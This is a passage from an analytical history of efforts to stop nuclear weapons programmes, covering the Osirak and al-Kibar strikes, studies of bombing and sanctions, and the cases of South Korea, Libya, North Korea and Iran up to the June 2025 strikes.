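Of the Begin Doctrine's two targets, Iraq came back with a stronger nuclear program and Syria gave up. One explanation, from Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, is that the effect of a strike depends on how much nuclear expertise the target already has. A country with very little may find the cost of starting again too high and suppliers too nervous to help. A country well on its way to mastering the whole process, from uranium ore to bomb material, has scientists who can rebuild, an investment to protect and a new reason to want a deterrent. Iraq in 1981 had several hundred trained people and a great deal of oil money. Syria had neither, and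 it depended on a single foreign supplier for a reactor that its own engineers could not have designed.

Secrecy may also have helped. Begin boasted of the Osirak raid and turned it into a standing threat, which publicly humiliated Saddam. Israel said nothing official about al-Kibar until 2018, so Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, could pretend that nothing important had happened and had no public insult to avenge. Assad also had reason to keep quiet because Syria had broken the treaty. Iraq had been able to go to the Security Council as a treaty member in good standing, but a Syrian complaint would have drawn attention to its undeclared reactor.

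Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, the Islamic State group overran the area around the site, and Assad fell in December 2024. A government fighting for survival was unlikely to restart a nuclear programme whether or not Israel had bombed it, so only the three and a half years between the raid and the war are much use for judging the raid's effect. Iraq had also made little visible progress three and a half years after its reactor was bombed, and it did not succeed in separating uranium isotopes until January 1986. A comparison of only two countries can't show how much of the difference between them was due to expertise, silence or the war.

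Inspectors had little access in Syria for most of this time. The IAEA visited the site only once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its governing board reported Syria to the Security Council, which did nothing. Assad's government began to allow some access in 2024, and his successors promised full cooperation. In September 2025 the agency told its members that samples from one of three other sites allegedly connected with the reactor contained many particles of natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. The new authorities said they had no information to explain the particles. So the project was probably larger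 than the one building Israel hit, but outsiders learned this only eighteen years after the strike, and after a change of regime.

### Sixteen attacks

Two raids are too few to show whether bombing works, so Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined every case they could find from 1942 to 2007. They found 16 attacks in which a state used force against facilities linked to a nuclear weapons programme to delay a bomb. They separated peacetime raids from those made during a war already under way, and assessed how important each target had been, how badly the attackers had damaged it, and whether the owner could replace it.

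They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Osirak and al-Kibar are the best-known examples. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombers missed or did not know where the important plants were. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors later identified more than twenty sites. Iran's raid on Osirak in September 1980, made by aircraft returning from another mission, caused only minor damage. In 1942, British commandos failed to reach the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear researchers. Hundreds of bombs dropped on the plant in November 1943 set production back by only a few months, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying away the remaining stock in 1944.

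Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that the attacks that delayed a programme came long before the target was near a bomb, when an attack has the weakest justification in international law. A state that waits until the danger is clear will have more plants to hit, some of them hidden, and the target's workforce will know how to replace them.

The findings deserve some caution because judging delay requires guessing what would have happened without the strikes, and informed guesses about Osirak have long differed widely. Several of the 16 attacks were also repeated raids on the same plant, so there are fewer than 16 independent cases. In Fuhrmann's survey, the strikes on countries without nuclear weapons hit the programmes of only four: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. The attackers' intentions are also hard to sort out. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times in the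 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic targets, so those raids provide little evidence of what a strike designed to stop a bomb can do.

Attackers also choose their targets, so the average delay across the programmes they bombed probably overstates what bombing would have achieved against those they left alone. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a companion study by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered doing so. Fear of the target's future conduct explained the decision to attack better than fear of retaliation or foreign criticism did. Even so, states held back in several of the hardest cases. The United States considered bombing Chinese nuclear plants in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, and India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at the last minute. All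 three programmes later produced weapons. Iraq and Syria each had one vital installation and no means of hitting back hard, which is partly why Israel bombed them.

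## South Korea, Libya and North Korea: sanctions that worked and sanctions that failed

The embargo on Iraq kept a nuclear programme from restarting, but it lasted twelve years, impoverished the country and ended in an invasion. The threat of sanctions can also work. In 1976 South Korea gave up a plutonium plant because the United States threatened to withhold money for a power station. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its centrifuges, after two decades of sanctions that mostly concerned terrorism. North Korea built its arsenal under some of the heaviest sanctions the UN has imposed. The three governments depended on the United States to very different degrees and had different reasons to believe that complying would benefit them.

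### South Korea and the French plant

President Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, began a secret nuclear weapons programme called Project 890 in the early 1970s because he had come to doubt that the Americans would defend him. The United States had reacted cautiously to clashes with North Korea in 1968 and 1969, and in 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw a division, about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops in the country. American documents edited by the historian William Burr in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017) show that the United States soon found out about the programme. In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported only a "visceral feeling" that defence planners wanted a bomb. By that autumn, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's staff had learned that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted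 one by 1977.

Park's main obstacle to building a bomb was getting plutonium. South Korea was negotiating with a French firm, Saint-Gobain, for a small reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. When the South Korean ambassador told American officials that the plant was too small to matter for weapons, they replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating".

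In opposing the plant, the United States was enforcing a stricter ban than the one South Korea had accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty allowed the plant, and IAEA safeguards would have covered the French equipment. South Korea had ratified the treaty in April 1975, largely because Canada demanded it before selling a reactor. Korean officials repeatedly asked why the Americans objected when Japan, which had not yet ratified the treaty, was buying a much larger plant from France. A memorandum to Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, records the doubts of the State Department's science bureau about how far the United States could legitimately press a treaty member over a plant "not inconsistent with legitimate peaceful nuclear intentions".

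The United States had plenty of leverage over South Korea, which wanted a second power reactor, Kori-2. South Korea had asked the US Export-Import Bank for a $132 million loan and $117 million in guarantees to help pay for it, according to an intelligence paper released by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Congressional committees had warned that they would probably refuse the money unless South Korea cancelled the French reprocessing plant. The United States also claimed a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from reactors it had supplied. South Korea accepted that claim in the summer of 1975, which left the French plant with less fuel to process.

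South Korea still refused to cancel in September and October. Habib and Lord detected "an element of bluff" and thought Park's government expected the Americans to give in. They recommended repeating the demand and telling South Korea explicitly that it would lose the $249 million in reactor credits and might lose future nuclear cooperation. They ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, stopping all private nuclear trade or threatening the alliance. Kissinger approved a tougher approach on 2 December 1975. Eight days later the US ambassador, Richard Sneider, reported warning the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications", according to a summary in the University of Maryland's digital archive.

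It is harder to settle how far the Americans threatened to withdraw their protection. In his history *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer quotes Sneider asking whether South Korea was prepared to risk its political and security partnership with the United States. He also reports that in May 1976 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told his Korean counterpart that a weapons programme would make the United States review the entire relationship. So the Americans did threaten the alliance, but in vague terms, and partly after Park had given way on the plant.

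The United States had good reason to be vague. Park wanted a bomb because he feared abandonment, so an explicit threat to abandon him could have made him want it more. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*, a study of the negotiations with France and Canada, quotes him telling *The Washington Post* in June 1975 that South Korea would have to act for itself if the American nuclear umbrella went away. A threat to reactor credits did not have this drawback. The United States could also carry out this threat with little harm to itself, and the threat would lapse if South Korea cancelled the plant.

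The credits mattered because the 1973 oil crisis had made nuclear power central to South Korea's economic plans. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) cites the political scientist Etel Solingen's judgement that the economy might have stalled without American equipment and fuel for the first plant. Canada could withhold reactors too. France might have weakened the threat by selling South Korea the reactors that the Americans refused to finance. But the French said they would not object to cancelling the reprocessing sale if Saint-Gobain recovered its expenses, which *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* put at roughly $4 million. A French official remarked that there was not much money in reprocessing sales anyway.

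Park ended the negotiations in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme in December. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* uses CIA documents to show that some of the work continued after 1976, partly because the Americans then planned to withdraw another division and their own nuclear weapons. Kissinger therefore overstated the result when he agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had dealt the project a "knockout blow", an exchange recounted in History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. In 2004 the IAEA reported that South Korean scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. As Lodal and Elliott had predicted, the pressure closed the quickest route to a bomb but did not remove South Korea's reason for wanting one.

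### Why the record makes sanctions look weak

Judging sanctions only by the cases where governments imposed them leaves out most of what happened in South Korea. The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks this way of judging sanctions is misleading in general. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that American sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear programme already under way but have deterred many governments from starting one.

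His explanation is a selection effect, meaning that the cases we observe don't represent all the cases that matter. Leaders consider the likely sanctions before they start. Those whose countries trade heavily with the United States, or rely on its aid and troops, have a lot to lose, so they don't start. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated ones that expected sanctions and decided they could bear them.

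Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose 30 governments want a nuclear bomb. Of these, 24 never start a weapons program because they expect sanctions to hurt them more than a bomb would help. The other six start and are sanctioned, and one of them gives in. Sanctions then succeeded in one of the six cases where they were imposed, or 17 percent, although the threat and the sanctions together stopped 25 of the 30 governments, or 83 percent.

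*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses the book that Miller developed from his research. One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, reports from the book that sanctions succeeded in three of the 22 cases where a programme had already begun, about 14 percent. He compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging a speed limit by the drivers who get tickets, when the law mainly affects people who never speed.

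A low success rate cannot prove the theory, because sanctions that deterred nobody could produce the same figure. Miller needed evidence about governments that never started a weapons program, so he compared the periods before and after the American threat became much more credible. Before the mid-1970s, the United States had not consistently punished governments that sought the bomb. Laws passed in 1976 and 1977 then required it, with some exceptions, to cut off aid to countries that imported enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and a 1978 law allowed nuclear exports only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. If the theory is right, dependence on the United States should have held countries back much more after these changes than before.

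Miller tested this using data on countries across the world from 1950 to 2000 and a list he compiled of American non-proliferation sanctions. He found that after the late 1970s countries dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that this deterrent effect accounts for much of the decline in new programmes. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*.

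South Korea and Taiwan started nuclear weapons programs despite depending on the United States, but this fits Miller's theory because they started before the laws of the 1970s, when they had little reason to expect punishment. Fuhrmann points out that the theory also allows imposed sanctions to work if the target expected none, or if it expected milder ones, such as American sanctions alone when many countries end up joining in.

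Other changes in the 1970s weaken the statistical evidence. More countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. Miller's result holds when he controls for treaty membership, but Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the collection by Saunders and colleagues, points out that it is hard to separate the effect of American policy from that of tighter supply. Andrew Coe adds that the Soviet Union was restraining its own allies at the same time. It seems safe to accept that the threat of sanctions deterred some governments, but it is much less certain how much of the decline this explains.

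Congress also could not make sanctions automatic. The United States imposed them on Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build a nuclear bomb.

Civil nuclear power makes countries easier to watch and to punish. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments of countries with a power reactor running or under construction, compared with 52 percent for countries without one. They overestimated it in 48 percent of assessments of countries with reactors and 15 percent for those without, so the extra attention increased false alarms more than accuracy. The government chose which assessments to declassify, which may skew these figures. Countries with power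 reactors faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which they were seeking weapons, compared with 9 percent for countries without them.

Some of the leverage came from control over nuclear fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting favoured accepting American demands because the United States controlled the fuel for nuclear plants that they expected to supply half the island's electricity.

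### Libya's bargain

Muammar Gaddafi, who seized power in Libya in 1969, tried for three decades to get nuclear weapons. In the 1990s he began buying centrifuge equipment from a smuggling network led by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. By then Libya was under heavy sanctions, mostly for other reasons. The United States had banned nearly all trade in 1986 over Libyan support for terrorism. In 1992 the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to make Gaddafi surrender two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. In 1993 the council also froze Libyan assets and restricted sales of oil equipment.

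Gaddafi handed over the suspects in 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions. In secret talks that year his envoys offered to discuss weapons as well, but the Clinton administration wanted to settle Lockerbie first. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys approached British intelligence with the offer that led to disarmament. That summer Libya agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of the Lockerbie victims, and in September the Council lifted its sanctions for good.

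Libya was still importing centrifuge parts during its talks with the United States and Britain. In early October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where searchers found thousands of parts bound for Libya. Gaddafi let a CIA and British team into the country later that month. On 19 December he announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within weeks American aircraft were flying the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee. The United States ended its trade ban in 2004 and took Libya off its list of states that sponsor terrorism in 2006.

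President Bush and his supporters credited the Iraq war for the deal with Libya. Silvio Berlusconi, then Italy's prime minister, said Gaddafi had told him he was afraid after seeing what happened to Iraq. The timing fits, since Libya made its approach as an army was assembling to overthrow Saddam Hussein over the same kinds of weapons. But Libya had been looking for a way out since the 1990s, so fear can at most have hastened the deal.

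The argument that sanctions led Libya to disarm rests on its need for investment. Its oil industry had been built around American equipment and companies, oil prices were low in the late 1990s, and Gaddafi faced an Islamist insurgency and many unemployed young people. But the UN sanctions had ended before he agreed to disarm. He could still bargain for an end to American sanctions, and he had already endured those for 17 years.

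In their 2005 article "Who 'Won' Libya?", Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock gave most of the credit to diplomacy that combined pressure with believable rewards. Britain and the United States dealt with Libya's demands in stages, so Gaddafi could see that settling Lockerbie had ended the UN sanctions before he took the larger risk of giving up weapons. They also made clear that they wanted him to change his policies and did not insist on removing him, an assurance Saddam never received.

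This explanation fits the sequence best, though it does not exclude the others. Sanctions gave Britain and the United States something to offer, and the invasion of Iraq made delay look dangerous. The seizure of the ship probably mattered most for how much Libya admitted. It showed Gaddafi that the two governments already knew about the centrifuges, so admitting to the centrifuges would reveal little. Reid Pauly recommends a similar remedy when targets fear that a confession will bring new demands.

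Libya also had little to lose by surrendering its nuclear programme. It had bought parts and bomb designs, but its engineers had got few centrifuges to work and had enriched no uranium.

### What governments took from Gaddafi's fall

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he sent his army to crush them. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months, until rebels captured and killed him. Only eight years earlier, Gaddafi had received sanctions relief and informal security assurances for disarming. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington research group CNAS, Miller counts the intervention among several American decisions that destroyed confidence in the rewards for disarming.

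Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said the Americans had tricked the country by promising it security and better relations in order to disarm it and then attack it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that month that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and shipped it to the West, and invited Iranians to compare the result with their own position. In 2018, Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea, and Vice President Mike Pence warned that North Korea might end as Libya had. A North Korean vice-minister called Pence ignorant, and Trump briefly cancelled his planned summit with Kim Jong Un.

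These statements are weak evidence of what the governments learned. North Korea had tested two bombs before 2011, and both governments had an interest in presenting their programmes as self-defence. It is also unclear whether continuing his programme would have saved Gaddafi. His engineers might not have had a weapon by 2011, and a nuclear bomb is of little use against a rebellion in one's own cities. He had also broken part of the agreement by not declaring some chemical shells, which his successors later found.

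Even so, Libya has damaged the credibility of American assurances. Any American president who now tells a hostile ruler that disarming will keep him safe will have to explain what happened in Libya. The promise of 2003 did not cover a popular uprising, but a dictator considering disarmament is likely to worry about one.

### North Korea in 1994

North Korea's nuclear programme was hard for outsiders to detect, and they had little they could withhold from the country to stop it. American intelligence spotted its reactor at Yongbyon in 1982, two years after construction began, and realised only in 1984 that the design suited plutonium production. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. By then, Miller notes, it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. It had no working nuclear power stations that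 depended on foreign fuel, and no alliance or significant trade with the United States.

The crisis came in spring 1994, when North Korea began unloading spent fuel from the reactor, which would give it plutonium for several more bombs. The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the Yongbyon site from the air. William Perry, the defence secretary, and his aide Ashton Carter later wrote that they were confident this could be done without spreading radiation, but expected it to start a war. Seoul, a city of around ten million people, lies about 50 kilometres from the border and was within range of North Korean artillery. According to Oberdorfer, commanders estimated that the first 90 days of fighting would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers, not counting civilians. South Korea's president opposed a strike.

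Unlike Iraq in 1981, North Korea could deter an attack with conventional artillery before it had a usable nuclear weapon. Threatening sanctions was also dangerous, because North Korea announced that it would treat them as an act of war, and the United States prepared to send reinforcements before asking the Security Council to impose any. White House officials were discussing the reinforcements on 16 June 1994 when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, would freeze the nuclear programme. Nobody outside North Korea has records showing whether Kim agreed out of fear or because he had wanted a deal all along.

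Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut the reactor, sealed the spent fuel and let inspectors stay. In return it was to get two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, and an easing of American sanctions. The freeze held for eight years. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors it had been building at Yongbyon and Taechon, and they fell into ruin.

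Neither side fully kept its other commitments. The United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, CNAS notes, and construction of the new reactors began only in 2002. North Korea had meanwhile started a secret enrichment programme. After American officials confronted North Korea about it in October 2002, the Bush administration had the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003, and separated the plutonium from the stored fuel, enough for perhaps five or six bombs. To punish cheating on enrichment, which was years from producing a weapon, the United States had given up a verified freeze on plutonium, which could produce one sooner. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

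### Sanctions on a state that already had the bomb

The Security Council ordered sanctions within a week of the test, and added to them as the tests went on.

| When | After | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
| June 2009 | Second test | Wider arms ban, and a panel of experts to report violations |
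| March and November 2016 | Fourth and fifth tests | Inspection of all cargo, and a cap on coal exports |
| August 2017 | Long-range missile tests | Bans on exports of coal, iron and seafood |
| September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports, and a cap on refined oil imports |
| December 2017 | Another long-range missile | Lower oil cap of 500,000 barrels a year, and workers abroad to go home |

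The sanctions on North Korea came in nearly the reverse of the order that Miller's theory recommends. For ten years they mostly covered weapons and luxury goods. The measures that could wreck the civilian economy came in 2016 and 2017, when North Korea already had an arsenal and had paid most of its cost. China, which accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's official trade, had delayed those measures because it feared the country's collapse more than its nuclear weapons.

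The later sanctions hurt North Korea. South Korea's trade agency estimated that the North's exports fell by about 86 percent in 2018. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the UN Security Council lifted the main economic measures of 2016 and 2017, a request that suggests the sanctions were doing damage. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon, and the talks collapsed. A year later Kim closed the border to keep out Covid-19, and the same agency estimated that trade fell another 73 percent, to about $860 million. The closure did damage comparable to that of the UN sanctions, but Kim stayed in power, so more sanctions of the same kind were unlikely to force him to disarm.

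The sanctions on North Korea also became easier to evade. Tankers pass oil to North Korean ships at sea with their tracking transponders off, and North Korean coal reaches Chinese waters in the same way. North Korea also raises money by hacking, which customs inspections can't stop. The UN's panel of experts was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks, dating from 2017 to 2023, that had brought in about $3 billion. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Thousands of North Korean programmers also earn salaries by working remotely for foreign companies under false identities.

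Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave North Korea a powerful customer. North Korea sent Russia millions of artillery shells and, from late 2024, more than 10,000 soldiers. The Open Source Centre, a British research group that studies satellite images, estimated that Russia supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of oil between March and November 2024, over twice the yearly limit that Russia had voted for. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April, but the sanctions remained in force because repealing them would need American consent. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed their own monitoring team. It publishes reports, but it has no UN mandate and does not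 include the countries whose trade with North Korea matters most.

In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had assembled around 50 warheads and had the material for up to 40 more. That September Kim Jong Un said he would talk to the United States only if it stopped demanding that he disarm.

North Korea's arsenal has revived the question Park raised in the 1970s of whether South Korea should build its own bomb. Polls regularly find that about 70 percent of South Koreans want one, but the country still depends on imported uranium, foreign trade and the American alliance. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) expect American pressure to be less effective in such cases because of a worsening balance of power, political polarisation in the United States and its declining legitimacy abroad. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process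 leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, half a century after it made the country give up a small reprocessing plant.

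## Iran: sanctions, an agreement and the bombing of enrichment plants

To restrain Iran's nuclear programme, outside governments have used UN sanctions, an oil embargo, sabotage, the killing of scientists, air strikes and, since February 2026, a war. In between, they negotiated an agreement that kept the programme small for about three years. Unlike North Korea, Iran has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is not known to have built a nuclear weapon.

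Iran has always denied wanting nuclear weapons. It points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows civil enrichment, and Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader from 1989 until 2026, issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The case against Iran dates from 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed an enrichment plant Iran was secretly building at Natanz. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted that programme, and told Congress in March 2025 that Khamenei had not restarted it.

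In May 2025 the IAEA reported on four places where Iran had handled nuclear material without declaring it. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours negotiated limits, analysed the report in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The association found clear evidence of safeguards violations but no evidence of a current illicit programme. The IAEA was also worried because former senior Iranian officials kept saying that the country could build a bomb if it chose to. Iran most likely wanted to be able to build one quickly but had not decided to do so. Most arguments about enforcement since 2002 have been about whether to treat that ability as a violation in itself.

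### Sanctions and centrifuges, 2003 to 2013

Britain, France and Germany tried negotiation first. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, blames vague wording for the failure of both agreements they reached. In 2003 Iran promised to suspend "all uranium enrichment" activities. It thought it could still make centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, but the Europeans disagreed. A second agreement, in 2004, committed Iran to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean giving up enrichment for good, and Iran refused. Iran restarted some of the suspended work in 2005, and in early 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council.

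The Council passed six resolutions on the programme between 2006 and 2010. They ordered Iran to stop enriching, barred other countries from selling it nuclear and missile equipment, froze the assets of named people and companies, and finally banned sales of tanks, warplanes and other heavy arms. Most Iranians could ignore these measures because Iran could still sell oil.

The United States and the European Union targeted Iran's oil exports in 2011 and 2012. Under an American law of December 2011, foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank risked exclusion from the US financial system, unless their countries significantly cut their purchases of Iranian oil. Such measures are called secondary sanctions, because they penalise third parties for dealing with the target. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment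 messages between banks, disconnected the main Iranian banks. From 2013, the remaining buyers had to keep their payments in accounts in their own countries, and Iran could spend the money mostly on local goods there.

The US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The economy shrank by about 9 percent in the two years to March 2014, and the currency lost more than half its value. Sanctions and bad economic management by President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government both contributed. The sanctions exempted medicine, but many foreign banks would not risk handling the payments, so patients went without some imported drugs.

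During the same years, Iran's enrichment programme grew from a single group of 164 running centrifuges in April 2006 to about 19,000 installed centrifuges by late 2013. Iran began enriching some uranium to 20 percent in 2010, and it also opened a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain. Sabotage broke some of the centrifuges, and Iran replaced them.

This record can be used to argue that sanctions failed or that they worked. Iran built most of its centrifuges while under sanctions, but it agreed to remove most of them once the oil and banking sanctions took hold. Hassan Rouhani also won the presidency in June 2013 after campaigning to end the country's isolation. The American position had changed too. The Security Council had been demanding that Iran stop enrichment altogether, but the Obama administration let Iran know that it might accept some, and the two governments began secret talks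 in Oman before Rouhani's election. Sanctions probably got Iran to accept strict limits, but there is little sign that they would ever have got it to give up enrichment.

### The agreement of 2015

An interim deal in November 2013 stopped the growth. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* recalls that it required Iran to dilute half of its 20 percent uranium to 5 percent straight away. The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015 between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Its main limits took effect in January 2016:

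- Iran could enrich with only 5,060 old-model centrifuges, all at Natanz, for ten years.
- It could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, enough for power-station fuel, for fifteen years.
- It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, also for fifteen years, and so shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia.
- It could not enrich at Fordow for fifteen years, and it had to fill the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete.

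Iran also accepted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. The IAEA also monitored the production of centrifuge parts. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. In exchange, Iran regained access to oil markets, foreign banks and tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets.

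The Security Council also had to lift its sanctions, but the Western powers feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back if Iran cheated. Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the normal procedure through a mechanism known as "snapback". Any of the other parties could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that vote, one Western government could restore the sanctions on its own. The provision was due to expire with the rest of the resolution ten years after the agreement's adoption, in October 2025 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

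Acton credits the agreement's success to its 159 pages of detail on what Iran could do, how inspectors would check and when Iran would receive sanctions relief. In early 2018 the American director of national intelligence publicly assessed that Iran was complying. The contrast with 2003 and 2004 supports Acton's argument about wording, and it fits the Chayes view that ambiguity causes many breaches. But precise wording could not save the agreement, because the party that broke it already understood its terms.

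### The withdrawal and the rise to 60 percent

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or the militias Iran armed across the Middle East. His administration restored the oil and banking sanctions and published twelve demands, which included ending enrichment altogether and withdrawing Iranian forces from Syria. European governments opposed the withdrawal but could not persuade their companies to keep trading with Iran, because few would choose the Iranian market over the American one.

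The economic damage was again severe. Iran's oil exports fell to a few hundred thousand barrels a day before recovering, mainly through discounted sales to China. But the sanctions produced no new agreement. Pauly's account of coercion would predict this, since Iran had been punished despite complying and now faced a long list of demands backed by the same penalty. When President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave it again, which Biden could not give.

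Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, then broke them in stages. It exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and cut inspectors off from its centrifuge workshops. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

| Date | Centrifuges | Highest enrichment | Outside pressure |
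|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 164 | under 5% | IAEA had reported Iran to the Council |
| Late 2013 | about 19,000 | 20% | UN, oil and banking sanctions |
| 2016 to early 2018 | about 5,000 enriching | 3.67% | Most nuclear sanctions lifted |
| June 2025 | more than 20,000 | 60% | American sanctions restored |

Uranium enriched to 60 percent has already received about 99 percent of the separation work needed to make it weapon-grade. Iran is the only treaty member without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated it. Iran had no obvious civilian need for so much, but could use it in bargaining. According to Tariq Rauf, who once headed verification and security policy at the IAEA, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output when the agency's board censured it in November 2024 (*Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, 2025). That month, Albright, Burkhard and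 Faragasso judged that Iran could make more weapon-grade uranium than it could have in August (*Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, 2024). Each round of pressure brought Iran closer to a bomb, but it did not make one.

### The attacks of June 2025

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened talks with Iran in April, with a deadline of about two months. During the talks, the IAEA's board considered the report on undeclared sites. On 12 June it found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, notes that this was the first such finding in nearly two decades. The board called on Iran to fix the problem urgently. It did not authorise an attack, and had no power to do so.

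Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel attacked that morning. Over twelve days it bombed nuclear sites, air defences and missile bases, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Israel had no weapon heavy enough to destroy the plants at Fordow and Natanz. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 13-tonne bombs on them, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths, and its missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

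Estimates of the damage diverged within days. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Pentagon's intelligence agency, in a first, low-confidence assessment that leaked to the press, estimated the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA then said Iran would need years to rebuild several key plants, and in early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the setback at one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months.

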